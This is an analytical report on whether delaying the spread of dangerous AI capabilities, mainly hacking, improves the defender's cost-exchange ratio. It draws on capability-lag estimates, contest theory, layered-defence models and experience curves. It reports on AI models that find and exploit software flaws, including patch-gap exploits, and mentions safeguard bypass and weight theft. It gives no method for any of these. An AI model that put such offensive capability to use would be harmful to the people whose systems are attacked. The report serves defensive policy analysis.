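# Defender learning curves and the attack-to-defence cost ratio when a dangerous AI capability spreads

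## What the cost-exchange ratio measures and why delay might change it

The cost-exchange ratio compares what an attacker pays for a successful attack with what a defender pays to prevent one. Military planners first used it to judge missile defences. It also applies to a dispute in AI policy over whether developers and governments should restrict access to systems that can help users break into computers or build pathogens. Others usually reproduce such a system within months, so a restriction mostly delays its spread. Supporters often argue that the delay is valuable because defenders will use it to make protection cheaper or better. Whether they are right depends on how fast costs change for both attackers and defenders, and the ratio combines those costs in one number.

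In April 2026, for example, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public and, through its Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their own code first. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the cyber capabilities of advanced models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the jumps in capability by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that April as among the largest since testing began.

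In mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produces) and run or alter the model on their own machines. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai withheld the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners before releasing them.

By its developer's own figures, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models at finding vulnerabilities but trails them at developing exploits. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives it 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests finding vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where a model must develop a working exploit for a real vulnerability, it scored 54.4 against their 78.0 and 76.5. These results suggest that bug-finding at the level of the best closed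 models became public before exploitation at that level. GLM-5.3's exploitation ability already has practical uses, though. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used it to turn Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders gain from an open release too. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's argument that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed-model companies otherwise control. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Many defenders therefore got the tool on the same day as attackers.

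Here, arrival means the moment when a dangerous capability becomes available to people who would misuse it, and delay means the number of months by which a restriction postpones arrival. Z.ai's two-week hold on the weights was a delay. Most of the four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 probably were not, because Z.ai would have needed time to catch up whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic's restriction may have added some delay, since rivals can train on the outputs of a public model, but nobody can tell how much from the two release dates.

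### The ratio and its origin in missile defence

Written out, the cost-exchange ratio is

R = A / D

where A is the attacker's cost per successful attack and D is the defender's cost per attack prevented. A higher R favours the defender. (Writers on missile defence sometimes turn the fraction the other way up.)

Pentagon analysts made this kind of comparison in the 1960s, under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, and concluded that the Soviet Union could offset an American missile shield for less than the shield would cost. Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, turned the idea into a test in a speech in February 1985, during the debate over Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. A new defence had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be cheaper at the margin than the offence it countered. "At the margin" means ignoring money already spent on radars and command posts,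 and comparing the cost of stopping one more warhead with the cost of adding one. If the warhead is cheaper, the opponent can answer every new interceptor by building more warheads, and the defender falls further behind with each round. The opponent has little reason to start this competition if the interceptor is cheaper.

Drones have made the test relevant again. Public estimates put the Shahed-136, the Iranian attack drone that Russia has used in large numbers against Ukraine, at roughly $20,000 to $50,000, and a Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor at about $4 million. Suppose, for illustration, that a drone costs $35,000 and an interceptor hits nine times in ten. One drone in ten gets through, so a successful attack takes ten drones and A is $350,000. Stopping one drone takes 1.1 interceptors on average, so D is about $4.4 million and R is about 0.08. Ukraine has also turned to small interceptor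 drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If each costs $3,000 and is assumed to hit only half the time, A falls to $70,000, but D falls to $6,000 and R rises to about 12.

In that second calculation, half the drones reach their targets, so a city might reasonably prefer the expensive defence. R does not measure the damage an attack does or the size of each side's budget. It also favours the defender more than Nitze's comparison does, because A includes the cost of the attacker's failed attempts, whereas Nitze compared the cost of one additional weapon with that of one additional interception. An R just above 1 therefore does not guarantee safety. These limits matter less for a question about delay, which concerns how much R changes.

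The same fraction works for software, but A and D cover different costs. A covers computing time, skilled labour and failed attempts. D covers finding a flaw, writing and testing a fix, and getting people to install it. Unlike an interceptor, one fix can protect millions of machines, but it protects only those whose owners install it. The share of machines with the fix installed is the coverage of the defence, and a cheap fix with poor coverage prevents few attacks.

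### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the most advanced models and the widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this limited period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it, so defenders might change these numbers.

Toner's argument starts from the observation that training the best model in the world costs more each year, while reproducing any given level of performance costs less. A government can therefore monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters, but to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, it has to watch more and smaller actors every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces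 in an ordinary plot of land were enough. She thinks an indefinite ban would become both invasive and ineffective. She does not conclude that the danger is small, and here she disagrees with those advocates of open models whose argument ends at the impracticality of control.

She recommends making heavy use of the interval, and many of the measures she suggests involve no AI. Operators of critical infrastructure could rework their security practices, and software firms could build the best available models into defensive products before attackers have equivalent ones. Her suggestions for biological threats include screening of DNA orders, disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and broad-spectrum antivirals.

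Toner thinks limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer by delaying arrival, and better forecasting can lengthen it by letting preparation start earlier, even before anyone has demonstrated the capability. She says the plan could still fail if the buffer is too short, if infrastructure is too hard to overhaul, or if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 is a mild example of the last of these. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and attributes every gain to further training. The ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 within about two months.

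Some of Toner's critics hold that defenders need no such period, because they can always use a newer model than attackers have. This would be a standing lag, a lasting gap, measured in months, between the AI defenders can use and the AI attackers can use. Toner grants that it would help in some cases and treats it as one part of the preparation. Access to a newer model does not by itself lead a hospital to replace its old equipment.

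*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps to show where preparation can help: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has a wider impact. Rules about which models companies build or release target development and spread, and the paper calls them capability-modifying interventions. Adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and targets the later steps. The paper compares this to climate policy, where countries cut emissions and also build flood defences.

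The three forms of adaptation are avoidance, defence and remedy. The paper illustrates them with spear phishing, in which a criminal sends tailored fraudulent emails to get into a company's systems. The company can avoid attacks by making its employees' contact details hard to find. It can defend against them by training staff and installing tools that flag suspicious messages. As a remedy, it can keep false documents on its servers so that buyers of stolen files cannot rely on them.

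These forms affect the cost-exchange ratio differently. Avoidance raises the cost of each attempt. Defence lowers the share of attempts that succeed, so the attacker needs more attempts. Both raise A, and what the company spends on them counts towards D. Remedy reduces the loss after an attack without changing the attack's cost or chance of success. A country with good backups and fast repair crews could therefore be much safer than one would infer from its R.

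Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to adapt, which consists of repeatedly assessing risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. A companion essay, AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, offers road safety as a precedent. Seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and new attitudes to drink-driving brought deaths down from around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. The precedent is encouraging except for its slow pace, because cars had been common for decades before deaths began to fall.

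### How long the buffer is now

Open-weight releases provide the most usable measure of the buffer because they permanently end the developer's control. Users can remove safeguards and run copies that nobody monitors. Several groups have estimated how far the best open models trail the best closed ones.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, measured the lag in general ability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three in an earlier Epoch analysis of 2023 to 2025. It grows to six months if the open model's estimated score must exceed the closed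 model's.

Edwards and Emberson think their figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show, though it acknowledges that its data are imperfect and that poor third-party hosting may have made some open models look weaker than they are.

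In July 2026 AISI estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, from June, matched models from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, since it rests on fewer tests, and the networks had no active defenders. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 matched a February model on cyber tasks, and that it matched a December 2025 model in overall ability. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months on its own set of offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

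The newest estimate, dated 16 October 2026, comes from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), which places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. If counted from the model's release in August, that puts it level with the frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview. AISI had warned in July that its own figure could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the April jumps, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found another leading Chinese model significantly less capable than the newest closed ones. The tests differ too much to establish that the gap is widening again. Four to seven months is a fair working range for cyber capabilities, and GLM-5.3's weak exploitation scores make the upper half of that range more likely.

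The buffer can be shorter than this lag if thieves take a closed model's weights, or users persuade it to ignore its safeguards, before any open equivalent exists. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama leaked a week after researchers got access to it. The buffer can also be longer than the lag, because the largest open models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

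A few months' delay helps the defender only if D falls faster than A during that time, and A can fall very fast. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that came out five months later, would cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices. Computing is only part of the cost of an attack, but a fall of that size shows why delay does not necessarily help the defender.

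Defence costs may fall along an experience curve, which relates a technology's unit cost to the total amount produced or used so far. Under Wright's law, the standard form of this curve, a learning rate of 20% means that each doubling of the total cuts the unit cost by 20%. The effect of extra months would therefore depend on how much defence people deploy in them.

Valuing a delay means comparing R at the delayed arrival date with R at the date the capability would otherwise have arrived. By what factor do the two differ if the delay is three, six or twelve months?

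## How a delay changes the ratio: the arithmetic

A simple model of how a delay changes R assumes that attack costs and defence costs each fall by a fixed percentage every month. It is only an illustration and does not come from the literature, though several published models give similar results.

Let A₀ and D₀ stand for the two costs on the day when the capability would have arrived without any restriction. If the attack cost falls at a continuous rate a and the defence cost at a continuous rate d, then after a delay of length t the costs are

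A = A₀ × exp(−at)

D = D₀ × exp(−dt)

where exp is the exponential function. Dividing the first line by the second gives

R = R₀ × exp((d − a)t)

so the delay multiplies the ratio by exp((d − a)t). The difference d − a is the net rate. R rises during the delay if the net rate is positive and falls if it is negative.

The starting costs drop out of the multiplier, which helps because nobody knows them well. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reports that estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by six orders of magnitude. An analyst who cannot tell whether R is 0.1 or 10 may still be able to tell how quickly one kind of attack is getting cheaper. A net rate for cyber as a whole would mean little, however. Lohn collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, lists 44 ways AI might affect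 cyber conflict, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer.

A cost that halves every H months falls at a rate of 0.693/H per month (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2). If defence costs halve every 24 months and attack costs stay constant, d is 0.0289 per month. A six-month delay then makes the exponent 0.173, and R rises by a factor of 1.19. The table gives this case and three others, all for a six-month delay.

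| Defence cost halves every | Attack cost halves every | R is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | (constant) | 1.19 |
| 6 months | (constant) | 2 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 1 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 0.71 |

A cost that halves every two years falls by 29% a year. That would be quick for most products, but it changes R by less than a fifth in six months. If both costs halve at the same rate, R stays the same, however fast that rate is. In the last row, the defender's costs halve in a year, but R still moves against the defender because the attacker's costs fall faster.

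R doubles if the net rate is high enough for the exponent to reach 0.693 within the delay. The next table shows what that requires, first with constant attack costs and then with attack costs that halve every year.

| Length of delay | Net rate needed, per year | Yearly fall in defence cost if attack cost is constant | Yearly fall in defence cost if attack cost halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|
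| 3 months | 2.77 | 94% | 97% |
| 6 months | 1.39 | 75% | 88% |
| 12 months | 0.69 | 50% | 75% |

Yearly percentage falls can't be subtracted from each other the way continuous rates can. If defence costs fall by 75% in a year and attack costs by 50%, defence costs end the year at a quarter of their starting level and attack costs at half, so R doubles. Prices for AI models have at times fallen faster than 94% a year. But attackers can also buy at those prices, so such a fall raises both a and d.

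### Counting attacks prevented

D is the cost per attack prevented, so it depends on how many attacks a defensive product blocks as well as on its price. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts on a company at $1,000 each, and the company buys a $10,000 filter that blocks 50 of them. The criminals spend $2,000 per successful attack and the company spends $200 per blocked attack, so R is 10. The table shows the effect of changing the filter's price or performance.

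| Price of filter | Attempts blocked | A | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 50 | $2,000 | $200 | 10 |
| $5,000 | 50 | $2,000 | $100 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 75 | $4,000 | $133 | 30 |
| $5,000 | 25 | $1,333 | $200 | 6.7 |

Halving the price doubles R. Raising the share of blocked attempts from 50% to 75% at the old price triples R, because each blocked attempt costs the company less and each success costs the criminals more. In the last row, the filter's price has halved but attackers have learned to evade it, so R is a third lower even though defence looks cheaper on a price list.

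In terms of rates, d is the rate at which the unit price falls plus the rate at which each unit's effectiveness, including its coverage, grows, and that second rate can be negative. *The Adversarial Discount*, a model of AI spending in cybersecurity, includes this possibility as erosion. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), offensive AI strengthens attacks and also weakens the defender's tools, and the loss from erosion grows with the amount of defensive AI in use. (The model has its own ratio called R, which runs the other way, so that a value above 1 favours the attacker.)

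The example also shows a weakness in the delay formula, which treats a and d as independent. A defensive improvement that makes successful attacks more expensive will slow or reverse the fall in A.

### A single postponement and a standing lag

Suppose a capability would have reached attackers in January, but a restriction delays it until July, and both costs follow the same path either way. From July onwards, R is the same as it would have been without the restriction. Attackers lose six months and start under July's conditions instead of January's.

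R would have fallen to 0.71 of its January value by July even without the delay, so the multiplier of 0.71 does not mean that the delay harmed anyone. For six months, nobody could misuse the capability. Such a result refutes only the additional argument that defenders will be in a better position when the attacks start. A delay can do harm if it changes the path of R, for instance by keeping defenders from a tool they would have used to repair their systems.

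With a standing lag, attackers always use AI that is L months old. They pay the AI prices of L months ago, so R is higher by a constant factor for as long as the lag lasts. If AI makes a task ten times cheaper each year, an attacker four months behind pays 10^(4/12), or 2.15, times as much for it as a defender with the newest model, and an attacker ten months behind pays 6.8 times as much. Rapid progress makes a standing lag more valuable, whereas a rapid fall in attack costs makes R worse at the end of a single postponement. A standing lag is harder to maintain than a single postponement because someone has to hold back every new model.

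The factors of 2.15 and 6.8 apply only to the part of the cost that AI drives down. If an up-to-date attacker would spend half their money on AI and half on human labour, a four-month lag multiplies the total cost by 1.58.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a temporary lag, in which a laboratory decides how many weeks defenders will have a new AI model before everyone else gets it. The defender has to find a software flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the published patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it has.

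When both sides moved together from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the defender's expected loss fell only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22 units. One unit is the damage an exploit does in a week if nobody has patched. Attacks became more frequent, rising from 0.27 to 0.34 on the model's scale. When the defender used Mythos Preview and the attacker was one generation behind, the loss fell to 9.47 and the attack frequency to 0.26. The first result resembles the row in which both costs halve equally fast, and the second shows how a lag helps the defender.

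The best window came out at 24 weeks, or 168 days. That figure is less trustworthy than the comparison, because Landolt and colleagues picked the weekly cost of waiting from a range in which the decision was not trivial and took the success rates from a panel of security experts simulated by a language model. With one flaw instead of two, the best window shrank to about 12 weeks.

A restriction can also delay defenders more than attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) treats the time that each side needs to find a substitute for a withheld model as random. Substitutes might come from theft, a foreign release or independent development. In the illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders take 1.43 years, which leaves the defenders about four and a half months behind. If costs fall tenfold each year, the defenders would pay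 roughly 2.4 times as much as the attackers for the same task.

Developers can try to avoid this by giving selected defenders early access. The head start then works only if those defenders finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders complete deployment, λ the yearly rate at which attackers obtain substitutes, and τ the length of the window in years. If deployment takes two years on average and substitution three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one would do hardly any better. The baseline assumes much faster deployment, just under five months on average, and with those values a six-month window succeeds about 60% of the time. The t in the delay formula is thus the time until attackers actually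 have the capability, which can be much shorter than the restriction a developer announces.

### From the ratio to an attacker's chances

R compares costs, and a rise from 1 to 1.19 is hard to interpret without some idea of how many more attacks would fail. Contest theory, a branch of economics, has a standard tool for this, the contest success function, which converts the efforts of two rivals into a probability of winning. Its best-known form bears the name of the economist Gordon Tullock. As *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) sets it out, the first side's chance of winning is

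x^m / (x^m + y^m)

where x and y are the two sides' efforts and m is a positive number (the paper uses γ). Only the ratio of the efforts matters, so doubling both changes nothing.

If attacker and defender spend the same sum B, the attacker can afford B/A units of effort and the defender B/D. The attacker's effort divided by the defender's is then D/A, which is 1/R, and the formula for the attacker's chance of success becomes

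1 / (1 + R^m)

At R = 1 this is 50% for every m. Raising R to 1.19 reduces it to 46% if m is 1 and to 37% if m is 3.

The exponent m determines how strongly an advantage in effort affects the outcome. When m is very large, the side with more effort wins almost every time. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of contest models, recommends the Tullock function with m = 1 for problems such as cybersecurity investment, where more spending brings steady but diminishing gains. Applying the function to R is somewhat circular, because A already includes the attacker's failures and so depends on the success rate that the function is used to calculate. The function is safer for comparing two values of R than for forecasting how many attacks will succeed.

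If p is the attacker's chance of success, a 1% rise in R lowers p by about m × p × (1 − p) percentage points. The drop is largest when p is a half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With m = 1, multiplying R by 1.19 lowers p from 9.1% to 7.8% if R starts at 10, and from 91% to 89% if R starts at 0.1. With m = 3 and R starting at 10, p falls from 0.10% to 0.06%. That change is negligible for any single attack, but it matters to a company that faces millions of automated attempts, because four in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded now fail.

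Attackers who want money also have a break-even point. Suppose that an attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds half the time, so each success costs $20,000. If cheaper defence cuts the success rate to 46%, the cost of a success rises to about $21,900, and at 37% it rises to about $26,800. A gang that expects to earn $21,000 from each victim would stop in either case, but one that expects $100,000 would carry on. Six months of modest progress in defence could therefore end one type of crime and have little effect on another.

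*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) builds this threshold into a game in which the defender commits to a level of protection and the attacker then responds. The defender can choose the cheapest level that deters the attacker altogether. In the model's illustrative baseline, an attack costs the defender 8 and is worth 4 to the attacker, so the defender may reasonably spend more on deterrence than the attacker would gain from attacking.

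### Many layers of defence

A hospital or bank protects its computer systems with passwords, firewalls, restricted permissions and monitoring, and an intruder usually has to get past several of them. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) works out what happens to such a system when AI agents attack it in enormous numbers and each attempt is different.

His first model is a blockade, in which at least one layer has to hold. If there are n layers and each fails with probability p, a single attempt gets through all of them with probability p^n. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts gets through is

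L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If an attacker makes five attempts against ten layers of defence that each fail 43% of the time, the chance of a breach is about one in a thousand. By the same formula, 27 such layers keep the chance as low against five million attempts. Defenders can offset a millionfold increase in attempts with 17 more layers because each layer multiplies the attacker's difficulty.

In the second model, each layer only has to slow the intruder while the defender searches for signs of a break-in. Lohn writes λ for the rate at which the defender detects intruders and τ for the time an intruder needs to get past a layer. An attempt against n layers succeeds with probability exp(−λτn). If AI speeds up both sides equally, λ rises and τ falls by the same factor, so each attempt's chance of success stays the same. But faster attackers can make more attempts each month. The cost model has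 a similar gap. When both costs halve, R is unchanged, but a criminal with a fixed budget can afford twice as many attempts.

Changes in relative speed have a far greater effect. With 20 layers and a million attempts, Lohn's formula puts the chance of at least one breach at 0.2% when λτ is 1. If attackers become twice as fast and defenders do not, λτ drops to 0.5 and a breach is almost certain. Restoring the old odds would take 40 layers. A 19% improvement in the defender's relative speed cuts the chance of a breach from 56% to 6% if λτ starts at 0.7, but makes no difference if it starts at 0.3, where a breach remains practically certain. Layering therefore works like a high value of m, because the chance of a breach responds very steeply to relative speed near the break-even point and hardly at all elsewhere.

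Lohn is unsure how much AI will change the relative speed of attackers and defenders. Many steps on both sides are already automatic, phishing has to wait for a person to respond, and the network limits how quickly anyone can copy files. Defenders can also slow some processes by requiring human approval for risky actions or locking accounts after failed logins. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

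The blockade model is too favourable to defenders if attackers learn from their failures. In Lohn's third model, once an attacker breaks a layer, it stays broken until the defender catches that attacker and repairs everything. He considers 100,000 attackers facing 15 layers, each taking about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. The chance that at least one of them gets through undetected is just under 5%. Doubling the number of layers, the attempts needed per layer or the detection rate lowers that chance to about one in a hundred million.

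All three models assume that the layers fail independently and that attackers do not share what they learn. Real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator's password that opens several of them, which makes the effective number of layers much smaller than the number a company pays for. Extra layers also slow down work and annoy users. If layers do fail roughly independently, though, defenders would gain more by using a delay to add a new kind of barrier than by using it to make an existing one cheaper.

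### An arms race in which gains accumulate

The delay formula takes the rates a and d as given. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two Federal Reserve researchers let the attacker's capability and the defender's protection affect each other over time. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) first suppose that attackers' capability grows at a rate g and that a bank's monitoring has to keep pace with it. If monitoring costs K a year at the start and r is the rate at which the bank discounts future spending, the total bill in today's money is

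K / (r − g)

With their illustrative values of 0.5 for K and 10% for r, monitoring costs 5 in total if attackers do not improve and 50 if they improve by 9% a year. A bank with a budget of 8 can no longer afford monitoring once attackers improve by more than 3.75% a year. Removing a dangerous function, for example by revoking an AI agent's permission to move money, costs 2 once, however capable attackers become. Nagaraj and Lee point out that monitoring limits harm that the bank can reverse, while removal rules out a catastrophe that it could not reverse.

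The steep rise in the monitoring bill depends on their model's assumption that the price of a unit of monitoring is constant, so d is zero. If that price fell at a rate d, the bill would be K / (r + d − g). With 9% growth in attackers' capability and a 10% yearly fall in the price, the bill would be 4.5 instead of 50, well within the budget. The result again depends on the difference between the defender's rate of improvement and the attacker's.

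Not every dangerous function can be removed, so they also model a stock of partial prevention, P, which grows as defenders harden their systems. Writing C for attackers' capability, the two equations are

dC/dt = C × (μ × exp(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξC

Capability grows at a rate μ and decays at a rate δ. Growth slows as prevention accumulates, and θ measures how effective that prevention is. Defenders add prevention at a constant rate π, while attackers create new openings at a rate ξ for each unit of capability. Attackers and defenders can balance, but the balance is unstable. On one side of a dividing line, prevention outpaces the attackers and the danger dies away, while on the other, capability grows without limit.

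A delay matters in this model if it takes the defender across that line. With the monograph's illustrative numbers, the balance is at a capability of 0.60 and a prevention stock of 1.61. Suppose attackers will arrive with a capability of 0.60, and a restriction keeps them out for one unit of time while defenders add 0.3 to their stock. A defender whose stock rises from 1.5 to 1.8 goes from eventual defeat to containment, but one whose stock rises from 0.5 to 0.8 still loses.

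If attackers choose how much to invest, prevention also reduces harm by discouraging them from investing. With θ at 1, one more unit of prevention cuts expected catastrophic harm by 63% if attackers keep investing as before, and by 86% if they invest less because their prospects are worse.

Nagaraj and Lee did not calibrate any of these values to real data, and they name the growth rate of offensive capability as the most important unknown. They also assume that the defender's capability does not develop over time. Defenders add prevention at the same rate π however much they have already built, so experience never lowers the cost of the next unit.

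## Whether defence gets cheaper with time or with use

In many industries, unlike in Nagaraj and Lee's model, experience seems to lower the cost of the next unit. The delay formula also leaves this out, because in it defence costs fall at a fixed rate d however many people use the defence. If costs instead fall because of use, a delay during which defenders deploy nothing will not make their protection cheaper.

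### Two laws that look alike

Wright's law takes its name from the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright, who observed the pattern in aeroplane building in 1936. Applied to the cost of defence, it is

D = D₀ × (z/z₀)^(−w)

where z is cumulative production or use, z₀ is its starting value and w is the experience exponent. Doubling z multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−w). An exponent of 0.322 gives a learning rate of 20%. According to Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, the vast majority of published learning rates lie between 5% and 40%, while minerals and fossil fuels mostly have exponents near zero.

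The rival account generalises Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubled at regular intervals. In the general version, the cost of a technology falls exponentially with time, as defence costs do in the delay formula:

D = D₀ × exp(−dt)

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that the two laws can be impossible to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate k, then z/z₀ equals exp(kt), and Wright's law becomes

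D = D₀ × exp(−wkt)

which is Moore's law with d = wk. With logarithmic scales for cost and production, a chart of cost against time and a chart of cost against cumulative production will then both show a straight line, whichever of the two is the real cause.

Solar panels fit Sahal's identity closely. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) used 41 years of data to estimate that module prices fell at a continuous rate of 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew at 0.318 a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an exponent of 0.38, or a learning rate of 23%. They got the same exponent by fitting Wright's law directly.

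Uneven production could in principle reveal the cause, because under Wright's law costs should fall faster after a busy year than after a quiet one. But cumulative production smooths out the differences between years. In the same data, the yearly growth of neoprene rubber output had a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for the growth of cumulative output. When cumulative output grows this steadily, its effect on costs is almost impossible to distinguish from the effect of time.

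### What the forecasting tests found

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six proposed laws by hindcasting. It fitted each law to the data up to some past year, forecast the following years and checked the forecasts against what happened. The data covered 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years for each. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A law in which cost depends on annual output, and therefore on economies of scale, did worse over short horizons. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

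One of the six laws let cost depend on both time and cumulative production, which is necessary to measure the two effects separately. It fitted past data well, but its forecasting errors were large and erratic, and Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. When two variables move together, many ways of splitting the effect between them fit past data equally well, and the fitted split then fails on new data.

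Lafond and colleagues later fitted each law to windows of five yearly changes for 51 technologies. Their Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, an advantage no real forecaster would have. Even so, these forecasts were only slightly more accurate than those from Moore's law. The two laws' errors were usually in the same direction and similar in size.

These tests compare forecasts when production keeps growing much as before, and in that case the choice of law hardly matters. But a restriction on an AI tool can change how much defenders use it without changing how much time passes, and the two laws then give different forecasts.

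The hindcasts also show how uncertain any cost forecast is over a few months. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: it follows a trend, but each year's random shock shifts the starting point for the next year. In the simplest version, the expected squared error of a forecast is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ the number of years ahead and m the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend.

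For solar modules, K is 0.153, larger than the average yearly fall of 0.121. If a forecaster estimates that trend correctly from five yearly changes and looks six months ahead, the expected fall is about 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.11, so the chance that the price will rise instead is roughly 30%. Even for solar power, one of the best-known cases of falling cost, the trend reliably outweighs the noise only over several years. A value of d therefore gives the expected benefit of a short delay, but the actual change in cost may be quite different.

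### The wartime evidence

Costs can fit Wright's law closely even when nobody learns anything from production. Suppose costs fall by 5% a year for unrelated reasons, demand would grow by 5% a year even at constant prices, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by 1%. Output then grows by about 10% a year. Costs fall half as fast as production grows, so a fitted curve has an exponent of 0.5 and shows a learning rate of 29%. Because falling prices raised production rather than the other way round, a government that subsidised production in the hope of moving down this curve would get no reduction in cost.

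To separate the effect of use from that of time, researchers need a case where production rises and falls for reasons other than price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found one in American arms production during the Second World War. Orders depended mainly on battlefield needs, and output rose quickly, levelled off and then dropped. Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling after the cut, which is some evidence against economies of scale as the explanation.

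The study used three sets of data: monthly labour hours for aircraft, ships and vehicles, the unit costs of 523 military products early and late in the war, and indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department. For each set, Lafond and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in hours, costs or prices came from experience with each product and how much from a time trend common to all products. The table converts their exponents into learning rates.

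| Data | Learning rate if time is ignored | Learning rate after allowing for time | Share of the fall due to time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours (152 series) | 16% | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs (523 products) | 7% | 4% | 60% |
| Contract prices (7 series) | 12% | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as its pre-journal version did, that experience and time contributed roughly equally to falling costs. For unit costs and contract prices, an analyst who ignored time would have overestimated the learning rate by more than two-thirds.

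The result for labour hours is the most robust of the three. In the contract prices, the effect of experience disappears if each series has its own time trend, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule one out. The split between time and experience also depends on the researchers' estimates of how much producers had made before the war. They think only implausible assumptions would put the share due to time above about 70%.

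"Experience" in these estimates covers anything that grows with cumulative output, including research and better machinery. Earlier work on the Liberty cargo ships, for example, traced much of the apparent learning to new equipment. Individual products also varied widely. Kazuhiro Mishina's study of the Boeing plant that built the B-17 bomber found that productivity stopped improving when production slowed, but this pattern did not hold across the larger dataset.

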